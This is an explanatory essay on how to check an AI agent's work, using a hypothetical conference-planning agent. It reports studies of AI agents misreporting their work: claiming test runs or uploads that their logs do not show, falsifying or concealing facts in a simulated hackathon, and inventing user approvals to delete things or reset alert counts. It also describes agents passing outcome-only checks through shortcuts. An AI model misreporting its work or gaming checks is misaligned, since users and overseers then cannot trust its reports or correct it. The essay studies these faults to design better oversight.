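| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1 / 8 | 32 / 31 |

The newer model made the older judges pass fewer failures but reject more good work. The Universal Verifier rarely passes a failure, but it rejects almost a third of the successes. Its developers used the staff-labelled runs to improve it, so 8% is probably a better estimate than 1% of how often it would pass a failure elsewhere.

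These results also depend on what counts as success. Xue and colleagues reported that WebJudge agreed with people about 85% of the time across six agents. On the 106 runs with outside labels, the version with o4-mini agreed only 64% of the time. The agent was different, and Rosset and colleagues apply a strict standard under which an unrequested purchase nearly always makes a run a failure. They reviewed 30 runs that the experts in *AgentRewardBench* had labelled successful and considered eight to be failures. A user who plans to rely on a judge would need to know whether its standard matches their own.

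The best published figures come from *CUA-Universe* (2026), a collection of tasks in 16 desktop applications. Three annotators, who didn't know the judge's scores, reviewed 30 runs the judge had accepted and 30 it had rejected from each application. Of the 480 accepted runs, 475 were complete successes and five were partial successes, which for the conference might mean a coach for only 15 of the 20 guests. Of the 480 rejected runs, 25 were complete successes. These results are far better than those of the 2025 judges, but the developers tested their own judge on their own tasks.

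Some summary figures make judges look more accurate than they are. In *StructAgent* (2026), a judge modelled on WebJudge agreed with people on 129 of 150 runs. It wrongly passed seven runs and wrongly failed 14. Most of these errors cancelled out, so its estimate of the agent's success rate was off by only 4.7 percentage points. That is good enough for ranking agents over 150 tasks, but a company with one conference relies on a single verdict, and this judge was wrong on 14% of runs.

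Simple agreement is also misleading when nearly all the cases are alike. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) tests a program that detects whether an agent verified its own work. In 75 of 81 reviewed traces, people found no verification, so a program that always answered "no" would have agreed with them 93% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

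Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The program's kappa was 0.29. Even that may be too high, because the reviewer could see the automatic labels and often confirmed all of them in one step. If an agent meets 97% of the conference's requirements, a checker that passes everything will be right 97% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

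The Universal Verifier's agreement with the outside annotators was about as high as their agreement with one another, with a kappa of 0.58. The annotators' labels weren't perfect either, and the annotators changed about one in six of them after reading the verifier's reasons.

### Twenty checks on one conference

Even a fairly accurate checker produces many false alarms when it has many requirements to check. Suppose again that the conference has 20 requirements and the agent has a 97% chance of meeting each. A checker examines them one at a time, wrongly flagging 5% of the met requirements and missing 10% of the unmet ones. These error rates are invented and apply to single requirements, so they aren't comparable with the error rates for whole tasks in the table.

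The calculation assumes that the requirements fail independently of each other, and that the checker's errors are independent too. The chance that one requirement passes the check is then

0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.9245

The first part covers requirements that the agent met and the checker passed, which comes to 0.9215. The second covers faults that the checker missed. If a requirement passes, the chance that the agent really met it is 0.9215 ÷ 0.9245, or about 99.7%. For all 20 together:

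(0.9215 ÷ 0.9245)²⁰ ≈ 0.94

So about 94% of the conferences that pass every check are truly complete, compared with 54% of all conferences before any checking. But a faultless conference has to get through 20 checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

About 64% of faultless conferences will raise at least one false alarm. Out of 1,000 conferences, the results would be:

| | Pass every check | Raise an alarm | Total |
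|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faultless | 195 | 349 | 544 |
| At least one fault | 13 | 443 | 456 |
| **Total** | 208 | 792 | 1,000 |

A clean result is therefore strong evidence that the agent met the 20 requirements, but only about one conference in five gets one. For the rest, someone has to look into the alarms. Conferences average about one false alarm and 0.5 real ones each, so this might take only a few minutes per conference if each alarm comes with its evidence, such as the two times that seem to clash. It would take much longer if the checker returned only "failed".

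Investigating an alarm doesn't always reveal the real fault. In about 22 of the 443 faulty conferences with an alarm, every alarm is false and the checker has missed the real fault. For example, a user could phone the caterer, learn that the flagged order is fine, and never discover that a coach leaves too early.

If errors share a cause, fewer faultless conferences would be affected, because a checker that misreads one supplier's date format may raise five false alarms at one conference and none at the next. The checker may also miss the same kind of fault every time. Running the same program twice won't reveal this, because it will give the same answer. Rosset and colleagues suggest running parts of their verifier several times and taking the majority verdict, which reduces random variation but doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake in every run.

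Lowering false alarms to 1% per requirement would reduce the share of faultless conferences with an alarm from 64% to 18%. A 1% rate is realistic for adding up a budget, but probably not for judging the tone of a welcome email. It might be best to let programs raise alarms about money, times and numbers, and have a model judge comment on the rest.

### Passing the check without reaching the goal

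An agent trained or scored against a check may learn to satisfy the check without achieving the goal. Dong and colleagues warn that tests that cover only the outcome can reward a result that seems correct but came from an invalid shortcut. On an event platform, an agent might set a booking's status to "confirmed" without hearing from the venue, and a program that reads only the status would pass it.

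Wrong passes can also affect training, because developers often train the next agent on runs that a judge marked as successful. Lù and colleagues point out that if 30% of the selected runs actually failed, the agent will learn to repeat those failures. *VibeLifeBench* includes tempting shortcuts, such as emailing a passport scan to an unfamiliar address, and gives its safety checks some of the largest weights. For the conference, the program could require a message from the venue's own address that matches the date and room before it accepts the word "confirmed".

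## The agent's own report that the work is done

The word "confirmed" also appears in the agent's completion report, usually with no message from the venue attached. A model judge can ignore the report, as WebJudge does, but a user can hardly do so because it may be the only place where the agent mentions that it changed hotels or stopped trying to book a speaker.

### Four ways to be wrong

A *false belief* is something the agent treats as true in its notes and messages although it isn't. An *omission* is a fact the user needs that the report leaves out, even if every sentence in the report is true. An *unsupported claim* is one that nothing in the trace supports, although it may be true. The most serious fault is a *statement the agent has reason to think false*, because something it has read contradicts it.

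| Fault | Example from the conference | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | The agent reports 20 hotel rooms for the night before the conference. It misread the email, and the rooms are for the night after. | The hotel's email |
| Omission | The agent reports "$1,700 under budget" and leaves out the 20% service charge in the caterer's terms, which it has read. | The caterer's terms |
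| Unsupported claim | The agent reports that the coach will meet the last flight, but it never compared the times. | A search of the trace for the comparison |
| Statement the agent has reason to think false | The caterer refused two of the nine dietary requests. The agent read the reply and reports that it has arranged all nine. | The caterer's reply |

One kind of false report can turn into another. Suppose the agent reads a refusal from the caterer on Monday that leaves two guests without lunch, then loses that message on Tuesday while condensing its notes. If it reports on Wednesday that it has arranged all nine meals, it is stating a false belief, because it no longer has a reason to doubt the claim. The 93-person mailing list in San Francisco began as one agent's unsupported claim and became a false belief for the others. Any of these statements would be a lie only if the agent intended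 to deceive, and a trace rarely shows intent.

Comparing the report with the trace will expose claims that the trace contradicts or doesn't support. It will also expose an omission if the checker knows what to look for. It won't help if the venue's website listed the wrong capacity, because the report will match the trace.

### The evidence behind "catering is arranged"

An agent might write "catering is arranged" in any of these situations, which run from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

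| What has happened | What can still be wrong | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| The agent intended to order lunch | Nobody has contacted the caterer | The agent |
| The agent sent the order | The order went to an old address or a spam folder | The agent |
| The caterer's system replied automatically | Nobody at the caterer has read the order | The agent and the caterer's software |
| The caterer confirmed the date, the address, 80 meals and the nine dietary requests | The kitchen makes a mistake or the van breaks down | The caterer |
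| Someone saw the right food arrive | The wrong guest takes a special meal | A person at the venue |

An agent can send the catering order without anyone's help, and an automatic reply requires only that the caterer's software is working. Confirming the details usually depends on someone at the caterer, but not on the user. Checking that the food has arrived requires a person or at least a camera at the venue, and can't happen before the day of the event. An agent that reports before then can therefore say, at most, that the caterer has confirmed the details.

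The ranking varies a little between suppliers. A hotel's automatic confirmation may itself create the reservation, in which case it is about as good as an email from the manager. An automatic reply from a caterer's enquiry form shows only that the form works. A bank record of the agent's deposit proves that the money left the account, but the caterer may still not have read the dietary requests.

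Evidence also goes out of date. The caterer's confirmation of 80 lunches doesn't cover the 15 guests the head of sales invited later. Until the agent writes to the caterer again, it only intends to order their lunches.

An agent's report can rest on weak evidence as long as the agent describes that evidence accurately. A user who reads "I sent the nine dietary requests on Tuesday and have had no reply" knows to phone the caterer, but would have no reason to call if the agent had written "arranged" instead.

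### What coding agents leave out

Some coding agents report steps that don't appear in their logs. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compares the agent's stated plan, the log of its actions and its final report in real coding sessions. In one session the agent reported "All tests pass", but the log shows only searches through the test files and no test run. In another, the agent reported that it had uploaded its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log ends with commands that only display the state of the files. The agents may have reported steps they only intended to take.

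The data set contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 actions. The researchers matched each claim in a report to at most one action in the log and calculated:

omission = 1 − (actions that the report refers to ÷ all actions in the log)

On average, a report left out 90.6% of the agent's actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. Most of these omissions are harmless, and the researchers point out that a report covering every action would be as long as the log. The user of the conference agent doesn't need to know about every hotel website it opened.

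To measure how much a reader could learn from the report alone, the researchers gave it to a language model and asked which of six broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, the agent had taken. The model's lists scored an average of 0.20 against the log, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Short reports are likely to score low because the researchers told the model not to add actions that the report didn't imply.

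About a third of the claims were about outcomes, such as a fixed bug, and only about 5% were about things the agent had not done. The most useful sentence in an agent's report on the conference could be about something it hasn't done, such as "I haven't asked the hotel about late arrivals."

Reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. The amount of detail in a report is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the work.

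The agents also abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. How far they departed from the plan didn't predict whether the developer would later correct the code, so changing the plan wasn't a fault in itself. But the researchers suspected that agents might still describe the abandoned plan in their reports. They tested this with a *repair index*:

repair = LCS(report, plan) ÷ |report| − LCS(report, log) ÷ |report|

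LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both records in the same order, and |report| is the number of steps in the report. Suppose the conference agent plans to request several quotes, compare them and order lunch. It then requests one quote and orders from that caterer, but reports that it compared quotes and ordered lunch. Both reported steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so the index is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5. A positive index means the report fits the plan better than it fits the work.

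The index was positive in 38.7% of the 2,327 sessions with all three records, and its median was zero. It tended to be higher when the agent had departed further from its plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because if the log contains every planned step in order, no report can fit the plan better than the log, and the index can't be positive. The index is also coarse, since it relies on about four claims per report and six types of action. The result is a reason to ask an agent which planned steps it dropped, but it is weak evidence of how often agents cover up departures from their plans.

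All the sessions were coding sessions, and 82.9% came from one product, Claude Code. A coding agent's log records almost everything the agent does to the code, but much of the work on a conference happens at the caterer and the hotel.

The researchers also had a language model judge whether the log supported individual claims, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model found support for 66 of the claims, but the human coder found it for only 36. Agreement was low (Cohen's kappa was 0.185), so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. The sample contained only claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, so it doesn't show what share of all claims lack support.

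### A simulated hackathon

In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied reports from models planning a simulated hackathon, an event where teams build software within a time limit. The hackathon had 60 to 120 participants and a budget of $15,000. The models worked through 14 connected tasks, starting with an outline and an agenda and ending with a plan for running the day.

One model, the performer, carried out the tasks. GPT-5-mini acted as its supervisor, commenting on each attempt and deciding whether the task was complete. The performer had at most three attempts at each task. For about half the tasks, the simulation added a complication, such as registration records with missing fields or a career fair at the same time as the workshops.

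After the last task, GPT-5 read the whole history as an auditor. It flagged an attempt as deceptive if the performer had made something up (falsification), withheld an important fact it knew (concealment) or been deliberately vague (equivocation). Under the auditor's instructions, an attempt counted as deceptive only if the performer plausibly intended to mislead for advantage, and estimates marked as such were allowed. In one run, the auditor treated an arithmetic slip as an honest mistake. It classified as falsification a figure that the performer had inflated tenfold and justified with a false formula.

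Xu and colleagues ran the hackathon with three models and also gave those models a chain of startup consulting tasks:

| Model | Hackathon: attempts flagged (%) | Startup consulting: attempts flagged (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| o4-mini | 55.7 | 31.3 |
| o3 | 62.4 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.0 | 63.7 |

Eight other models did only the consulting tasks, with rates from 21.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79.3% for a March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3.

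The hackathon's tasks may partly explain its higher rates. The performer could only write text, yet one task was to "summarize and confirm" guest speakers and mark each as invited, confirmed or pending. It had no way to contact a speaker, so it would have had to invent any confirmation. It could honestly have marked everyone as pending, but it also had to satisfy a supervisor that the task was finished.

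Three experts labelled 155 attempts from ten runs, and the auditor agreed with them fairly well (kappa = 0.73), though it had to infer intent from what the performer wrote. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the simulation was designed to put them under pressure. These percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often a current agent would misreport its work on a real conference.

In the consulting runs, the supervisor told Gemini 2.5 Pro to state which earlier round a document came from. Two tasks later, the model wrote that it had "internalized" the rules on tracing its sources, then made the same mistake again. If the conference agent writes "I have double-checked every booking", that statement needs evidence as much as the bookings do.

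The auditor also flagged more of GPT-4o's attempts when given the full history (63.7%) than when given only the step after each complication (51.1%). A user comparing reports might likewise notice that a caterer who was "waiting to hear from the kitchen" on Tuesday was "confirmed" on Thursday, with no email in between.

Pressure seemed to raise the rate, at least up to a point. DeepSeek V3.1's rate rose from 20.7% with mild complications to 47.8% with critical ones. GPT-4o's rate also rose, but fell at the critical level, where the model tended to respond with a statement about being honest. The estimates are imprecise but give a reason to be careful with messages such as "this has to be finished tonight".

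### What Anthropic measures in its own models

Anthropic screens training episodes for what it calls a model lying about its own work, meaning that the model's final self-report contradicts what it did. The company describes this screening in its *System Card* (2026), which presents test results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards.

On the same training environments, the classifier flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for Opus 4.6, the oldest model in the comparison. Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. Training tasks may differ a good deal from the jobs users give agents.

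This figure doesn't cover reports that contain no false statements but leave out bad news. Anthropic tests for that by giving a model a coding transcript with hidden failures, such as failed tests or missing features, and an open-ended request to summarise the work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's account of the June system card for the previous models, puts the rate of dishonest summaries at 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6.

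These numbers are second-hand. If they are right, Sonnet 4.6 did badly when it had to disclose a failure without being asked, although the September classifier flagged direct contradictions in only 0.46% of its training episodes. The two tests are too different for an exact comparison. Still, a user who finds no false statement in the agent's conference report has little reason to trust that the report mentions the two guests without a lunch.

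According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. But it is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When told in its setup instructions to assert something it knows is false, it complies more often if it judges the harm to be low. A company that sells an event-planning agent could write such instructions to keep the agent's reports cheerful, and users would normally never see the instructions.

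Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 also found a few invented approvals. In one case, the model needed the user's explicit approval to delete something, and it made up a quotation from the user. In another, it was counting consecutive alerts that no human had answered, and it reset the count after claiming that a user had told it "well done Claude!" Such cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Even so, if the conference report states that the brand manager has approved the signs, it should link to the brand manager's own message.

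Anthropic ran these tests on its own models and chose the definitions. It acknowledges that its main behavioural audit has relatively thin coverage of very long tasks, which would include planning a conference. The 0.18% and the 62.4% for o3 in the simulated hackathon measure different things. Anthropic's classifier looks for clear contradictions in final reports, while Xu and colleagues' auditor looked for any deception in any attempt, in situations designed to encourage it.

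### A better report for the conference

Instead of "all done, $1,700 under budget", the agent could begin with what the user needs to act on:

> The conference isn't ready yet. The hotel will hold 20 rooms until Friday, and I need your approval to book them. The caterer hasn't confirmed two of the nine dietary requests. Quoted prices come to $38,300, but tax and service charges would raise the total to $40,420, which is $420 over your cap.

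A table would follow, with a row for each requirement. These are some of the rows:

| Requirement | Status | Evidence | Assumption | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at most $40,000 | At risk | Seven quotes, caterer's terms, venue's tax rate | The cap includes tax and charges | Final invoices |
| Venue | Booked | Signed contract with the date and both rooms | Staff will open the building on time | Condition of the rooms |
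| Lunch for 80 guests | Confirmed | Caterer's email | The six speakers don't need lunch | Whether they do |
| Nine dietary requests | Seven confirmed | Caterer's email | Someone hands each meal to the right guest | Who that will be |
| Hotel for 20 guests | Not booked | Written offer, valid until Friday | No guest needs a second night | Late arrivals |
| Coach from the airport | Booked | Coach confirmation, guests' flight times | The last flight is on time | How long the driver will wait |
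| Six speakers in two tracks | Five confirmed | Speakers' emails, program's check for double bookings | The sixth speaker will accept | Which talks customers most want to see |
| Signs follow the brand guide | Draft | Program's check of logo size and colours | The rooms won't change | Brand manager's opinion, printed colours |

The agent still fills in the cells, and any of them could contain one of the four faults, but the format makes some faults easier to find. If each piece of evidence links to the original email or contract, a program can check that the caterer's message exists and contains the number 80. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* suggests that interfaces mark any claim about an outcome that no action in the log verified. For the conference, a program could change "confirmed" to "unsupported" whenever the link is missing.

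Another model could compare the table with the trace, but it might favour work by models like itself. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when the prompt attributed them to Claude. Leaving the agent's name out of the prompt, or using a model from another developer, would be sensible.

### Is such a report too long to read?

With 20 requirements, this table would have 80 cells in addition to the list of requirements. A busy user might ignore it and miss the agent's careful account of the coach driver's waiting time. The opening paragraph is short enough to read on a phone, but the agent again chooses what to leave out, which was part of the original problem.

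The user can limit that choice before the work begins. For example, the brief could require the opening paragraph to list every unmet hard requirement, every deadline in the coming week and every cost that might push spending over the cap. A program could then test whether the paragraph matches the table. The user could also agree the list of requirements with the agent in advance. The agent would then have to include a row for transport even if it had done nothing about it, and the user would notice the empty cell more easily than a missing sentence.

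An agent could also make the important warnings hard to find by listing every assumption, however safe. It should include an assumption only if the user could check it or might decide differently because of it. For example, it should report assuming that the six speakers don't need lunch, because the user can correct this with a one-line reply and the caterer can still change the order.

In later reports, the agent could send only the rows affected by a change, such as the 15 extra guests. A small job doesn't need the table. If the agent was asked to fill an online cart with a pizza, garlic puffs and fries, the user needs only a current picture of the cart.

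## The argument that the user has to review the work

A full table or a picture of a cart from the agent helps only a user who looks at it. In *AI can plan your dream event*, a December opinion piece in Newsweek, Konsel-Taylor (2026) advises anyone planning a wedding, a major celebration or a trip to "use AI to spark ideas, not make the final call". She also says they should confirm bookings directly with the venue or hotel and speak to a person before sending money.

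Konsel-Taylor founded an event-planning company in Omaha, so she knows the work, but her company also stands to gain if customers distrust AI agents. She cites a survey which found that AI recommendations had directed one in six of the travellers who used them to a place or activity that didn't exist. This is weak evidence, because an agent that has to get confirmation from a hotel would probably notice if the hotel didn't exist. Her account of a corporate client is more relevant. The client's guests had extremely specific catering requirements, and meeting them took direct conversations with suppliers she trusted. But a professional planner did the checking, so the example supports human review without showing that the user has to do it.

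### Three claims in one sentence

"The user has to review the work" can mean at least three things:

- The *acceptance claim*: the goal doesn't count as achieved until the user accepts the result.
- The *evidence claim*: the user has evidence that no other checker has.
- The *authority claim*: only the user may agree to certain commitments, such as the venue's contract.

A user could satisfy the acceptance claim by approving the conference without opening any attachments. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a 2026 survey of AI systems that do scientific research, points out that if a record contains only "accept" or "reject", nobody can tell whether the reviewer checked the work carefully or approved it without looking. The evidence claim requires the user to look at the details or at least answer questions about them. The authority claim requires the user to decide before the agent signs anything,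 so reviewing the finished work is too late, as it was for the catering order in Manchester.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for building software around agents, makes a similar distinction. It says human oversight is necessary when the agent needs human authority, judgement about the context or clarification of what the user wants. Otherwise, routine work should continue without a person as long as it stays within declared limits. So someone could accept all three claims and still think the user should not review most of the work on the conference.

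### The premises

The argument for user review goes roughly like this:

1. The user's judgement settles some of the requirements.
2. The brief leaves out things that the user knows.
3. The user bears the loss if the event goes wrong and often can't undo it, because the event happens only once.
4. The other checks make enough mistakes to matter.

Therefore, the user should review the work before anyone treats the goal as achieved.

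The third premise needs a small correction, because mistakes can also harm people other than the user. If a guest with a nut allergy gets the wrong lunch, the guest suffers most. The user can't accept that risk for the guest, though they can accept an ugly sign for the company.

### A planner or a second agent instead

The first premise is most plausible for soft requirements, such as the tone of the welcome speech, but people often let someone else judge such things. A company that hires a professional planner may leave the flowers and the menu to the planner's taste, and a planner who has run 50 conferences will notice that a 20-minute lunch is too short. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that rigorous monitoring of high-consequence tasks can cost so much that a human delegate becomes cheaper than an AI one. In that case the company should hire the planner to organise the conference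 rather than only to check the agent's work.

A second agent would cost less than a planner and could read every email. It might well catch a double-booked speaker, as Claude Fable 5 caught the faults in the print files in San Francisco. But it would work from the same brief and emails as the agent it was checking. If two of the 80 customers are in a legal dispute and only the user knows, neither the planner nor the second agent has any reason to seat them apart.

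Given this objection, the acceptance claim holds only in a weaker form, that the user or someone the user has chosen has to accept the result. The authority claim also holds in a weaker form, since a company can let a planner sign contracts, but the planner can't do so without the company's agreement. The evidence claim holds only for facts like the legal dispute. For most other faults, a planner probably has better evidence than the user.

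The user's acceptance also doesn't guarantee that the goal has been achieved, whoever plans the event. A total of $40,420 is still over the cap after the user accepts it, and the event can still go badly after the user accepts the arrangements a week early.

### A fuller brief instead

If the brief leaves out the legal dispute, the user could add it. One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, a post by a business school professor, recommends that people who delegate to AI write down what they want and why, what "done" looks like, the limits of the agent's authority and what it should check before reporting that it has finished. One reader commented that the agent could interview the user to write this document. An agent that asked "Is there anyone who shouldn't sit together?" would learn about the dispute before drawing up the seating plan, which is better than leaving the user to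 find the mistake later.

But users can't write down a preference they haven't formed yet. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues list users' "subjective and changing correctness criteria" among the difficulties of checking an agent's work. Another reader of the post objected to its treating repeated rounds of delegation as mere inefficiency, because evaluating results always makes this reader rethink the original plan. The user's knowledge can change too. If the two customers settle their dispute a week before the conference, or a third customer joins the dispute, the brief will be out of date.

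A fuller brief therefore weakens the evidence claim without removing it, and at some point writing the brief takes longer than reviewing the work. It weakens the authority claim more, because the user can give permission in advance. For example, the brief could allow the agent to sign any contract under $2,000 that the company can cancel for free until two weeks before the event. The $12,000 venue would still need separate approval. If the user's own limit is $10,000, that approval has to come from a director, so "only the user" isn't always accurate.

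### Refundable bookings

The third premise depends on losses that the user can't reverse, and an agent can avoid some of these by choosing refundable bookings. If the hotel allows free cancellation until the week before, the agent can reserve the rooms now and the user can change them later. It is sensible to request refundable bookings in the brief, although flexible rates often cost more. The cancellation deadline also gives the user a date by which to review the booking.

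An agent can't take back a message to 80 customers. If it invites them for the wrong day, it can send a correction, but some may already have bought flights. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of agents' actions through the company's public API appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. But nearly half of all the actions studied were in software engineering, and an agent that plans events would send such emails much more often.

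Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied how people feel about actions like these. They had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five tasks, then rate from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The average was 4.65 for an email to a professor, but only 2.40 for checking which version of an assignment to submit, even though the researchers had designed it as the highest-stakes task. In that task, the agent only picked out a file, and the student could check it before using it.

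All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues use the term *delegation regret* for a user's dissatisfaction when an agent does something well that the user wouldn't have authorised. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written and still thought it should have stopped for a review. A user who tells the conference agent to "send the invitations" might likewise mean "after I've seen them".

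The study was small, and the students were new to agents. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the students objected because the email was irreversible or because another person would see it. The ratings also measure what users want, whereas the authority claim is about who may commit the company. An agent could follow the company's rules exactly, and its user might still wish it had asked first.

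Refundable bookings therefore weaken the evidence claim for hotel rooms, since a mistake costs less. They don't weaken the authority claim for invitations, or for any booking whose refund deadline has passed. They don't affect the acceptance claim either, because the user can dislike a hotel even if it gives refunds.

### When review pays

Even if all four premises are true, a review may not be worth the time. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) notes that exhaustive review "would forfeit the point of delegation". A review pays if

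*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the work contains a serious fault, *d* is the chance that the review finds it, *L* is the loss that finding it would avoid, and *C* is the cost of the review.

Suppose a conference has a 20% chance of a serious fault, a review by the user would catch it half the time, and catching it would save $3,000. The review is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × $3,000 = $300. If it takes two hours of the user's time at $50 an hour, it costs $100, so the user should do it. These figures are invented, but the review would still be worth doing if the user caught the fault only one time in five.

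The answer reverses for a low-stakes task that is easy to undo. If the agent reserves a table for a team lunch, a mistake might cost about $20 in inconvenience. With the same chances, checking the reservation is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × $20 = $2. A ten-minute check would take about $8 of the user's time, so it makes more sense to trust the agent and occasionally end up with the wrong table. A five-second glance at the confirmation would still be worthwhile.

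*L* is the loss the user can still avoid, so it shrinks as the event approaches. Three weeks ahead, the user can move a badly timed coach with one phone call, but on the morning of the event 20 people may need taxis. If a review the day before could save only $900 of the $3,000, it would be worth $90 and no longer cover its cost.

The user can also apply the rule to decide who should do the review. A planner who found 80% of serious faults would provide a benefit of $480. The user's own review has a net benefit of $200, so paying the planner is better if the fee is below $280.

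*Management as AI superpower* applies similar reasoning to the decision whether to delegate at all. It considers a seven-hour task that an AI model does acceptably 72% of the time, where an expert needs an hour to check the result. Someone who always tried the AI first and redid the failures would save three hours on average, even after the time spent on requests and checks.

### How long to keep looking

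The chance of finding a fault depends on how long the user looks. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this with an old result from search theory. If *V* is the time spent checking and *κ* is the average time it takes to find a fault that is there, the chance of finding it is

*d* = 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*)

The first hour finds the most, and each further hour finds less. Lijo also derives the error rate below which checking stops being worthwhile:

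*q*† = *κ* ÷ (*c* − *R*)

In this formula, *c* is the time lost later if a fault is missed, and *R* is the time it takes to repair a fault found in the review. If finding a fault takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten minutes and missing it leads to a loss of 600 minutes, then *q*† is about 0.85%. A user should check the work of an agent that makes mistakes more often than that.

For the conference, a 50% chance of success in two hours means that *κ* is about 2.9 hours. The avoidable loss of $3,000 equals 60 hours of the user's time, so *q*† is about 4.8%. With a 20% chance of a fault, the best review lasts about four hours, and the user would find the fault, if there is one, 76% of the time. That is twice as long as in the simple calculation, and it raises the net benefit from $200 to about $250. The four hours are only a rough guide, because the model assumes that at most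 one fault matters and that the user searches at a steady rate.

A user who doesn't know the agent's true error rate should probably err toward overestimating it. Under Lijo's assumptions, overrating a very unreliable agent by a factor of ten leads to nearly five times the loss of underrating it by the same factor. The overconfident user also seems more efficient, because the time saved is obvious immediately and the missed faults appear later.

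### The case for less review as agents improve

The main objection to the fourth premise is that the checks that make errors today may soon stop making them. If the chance of a serious fault fell from 20% to 5%, the two-hour review would be worth $75, less than it costs. Some people have already acted on this objection.

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team at the software company StrongDM with the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans". McCarthy justifies the rule by an improvement in agents in late 2024. Until then, he writes, when agents worked on a program for a long time, mistakes accumulated until the program collapsed. With a new version of Claude 3.5, long pieces of work "began to compound correctness rather than error". Ordinary tests were still not enough, because agents found ways to pass them without doing the job.

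The team therefore writes "scenarios", which describe what a user wants to do from start to finish, and often stores them outside the code so that the agent can't rewrite them. A model then estimates how many of the program's runs would probably satisfy the user. The team also built imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs, where it can run thousands of scenarios an hour.

People still have to decide which scenarios matter. The imitation services are harder to copy for event planning, because rehearsing a conference with an imitation caterer would reveal little about the real one. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises a different concern, that the approach "inverts how we assign responsibility for software behavior" and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. This concern about who is responsible for faults would apply even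 if the agents made fewer of them than people do.

Anthropic makes a more limited proposal in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which explains why the company replaced most requests for approval in its coding agent with an automatic check that blocks risky actions. In its study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the agent's ordinary requests. They rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

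This is good evidence against asking the user of the conference agent to approve every email, but much weaker evidence against having the user review the conference. The automatic check screens for actions that are irreversible, destructive or outside the user's own systems, but it doesn't test whether the user would like the result. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. Plans may need changing more often, but users also seem to have more to contribute to them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

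Experienced users of the same agent give it more freedom but also interrupt it more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that new users let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", not approving every action. It adds that software is unusually easy to test before release, so the pattern may not apply to other work. A conference can't be tested in the same way, and the user can't recall invitations by interrupting the agent after it has sent them.

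*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position, arguing that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing only its output and need to supervise the agent while it works. For the conference, this supports reviewing the plan before the agent books anything, but it's a less persuasive reason to watch the agent compare 40 hotel websites.

### How a user would know that the agent is good enough

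An agent may become reliable enough to need no review before anyone can show that it is. Lijo calculates how many faultless results in a row a user would have to check to be 95% confident that the error rate is below *q*†. The answer is 352 for the error rate of 0.85% and 61 for the conference's 4.8%. A company that holds one conference a year can't collect that evidence, and the agent's model will probably change several times before the second event.

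An agency that runs hundreds of similar events could measure how reliably an agent does each task, and so could the company that sells the agent, if its customers shared their results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests that people could fully delegate tasks on which agents are consistent and safe, but still check critical decisions in less predictable tasks. Agents might meet that standard for booking hotel rooms long before they meet it for choosing which talks to schedule at the same time.

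Reviews can make an agent look better than it is. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this *masking*. In one of his examples, the agent gets about 67% of its work right and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors, so 90% of the finished work is right. Judging the agent by the finished work alone would overestimate it by about 35%. The company could make this mistake after three successful conferences if the user had quietly corrected the coach times before each one. The company should record the user's corrections and use them to decide whether the agent needs less review.

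Better agents could also make a short review more useful by directing the reviewer to the work most likely to be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work, and the other needed review of 29.6%. Perhaps the second was better at identifying its likely mistakes.

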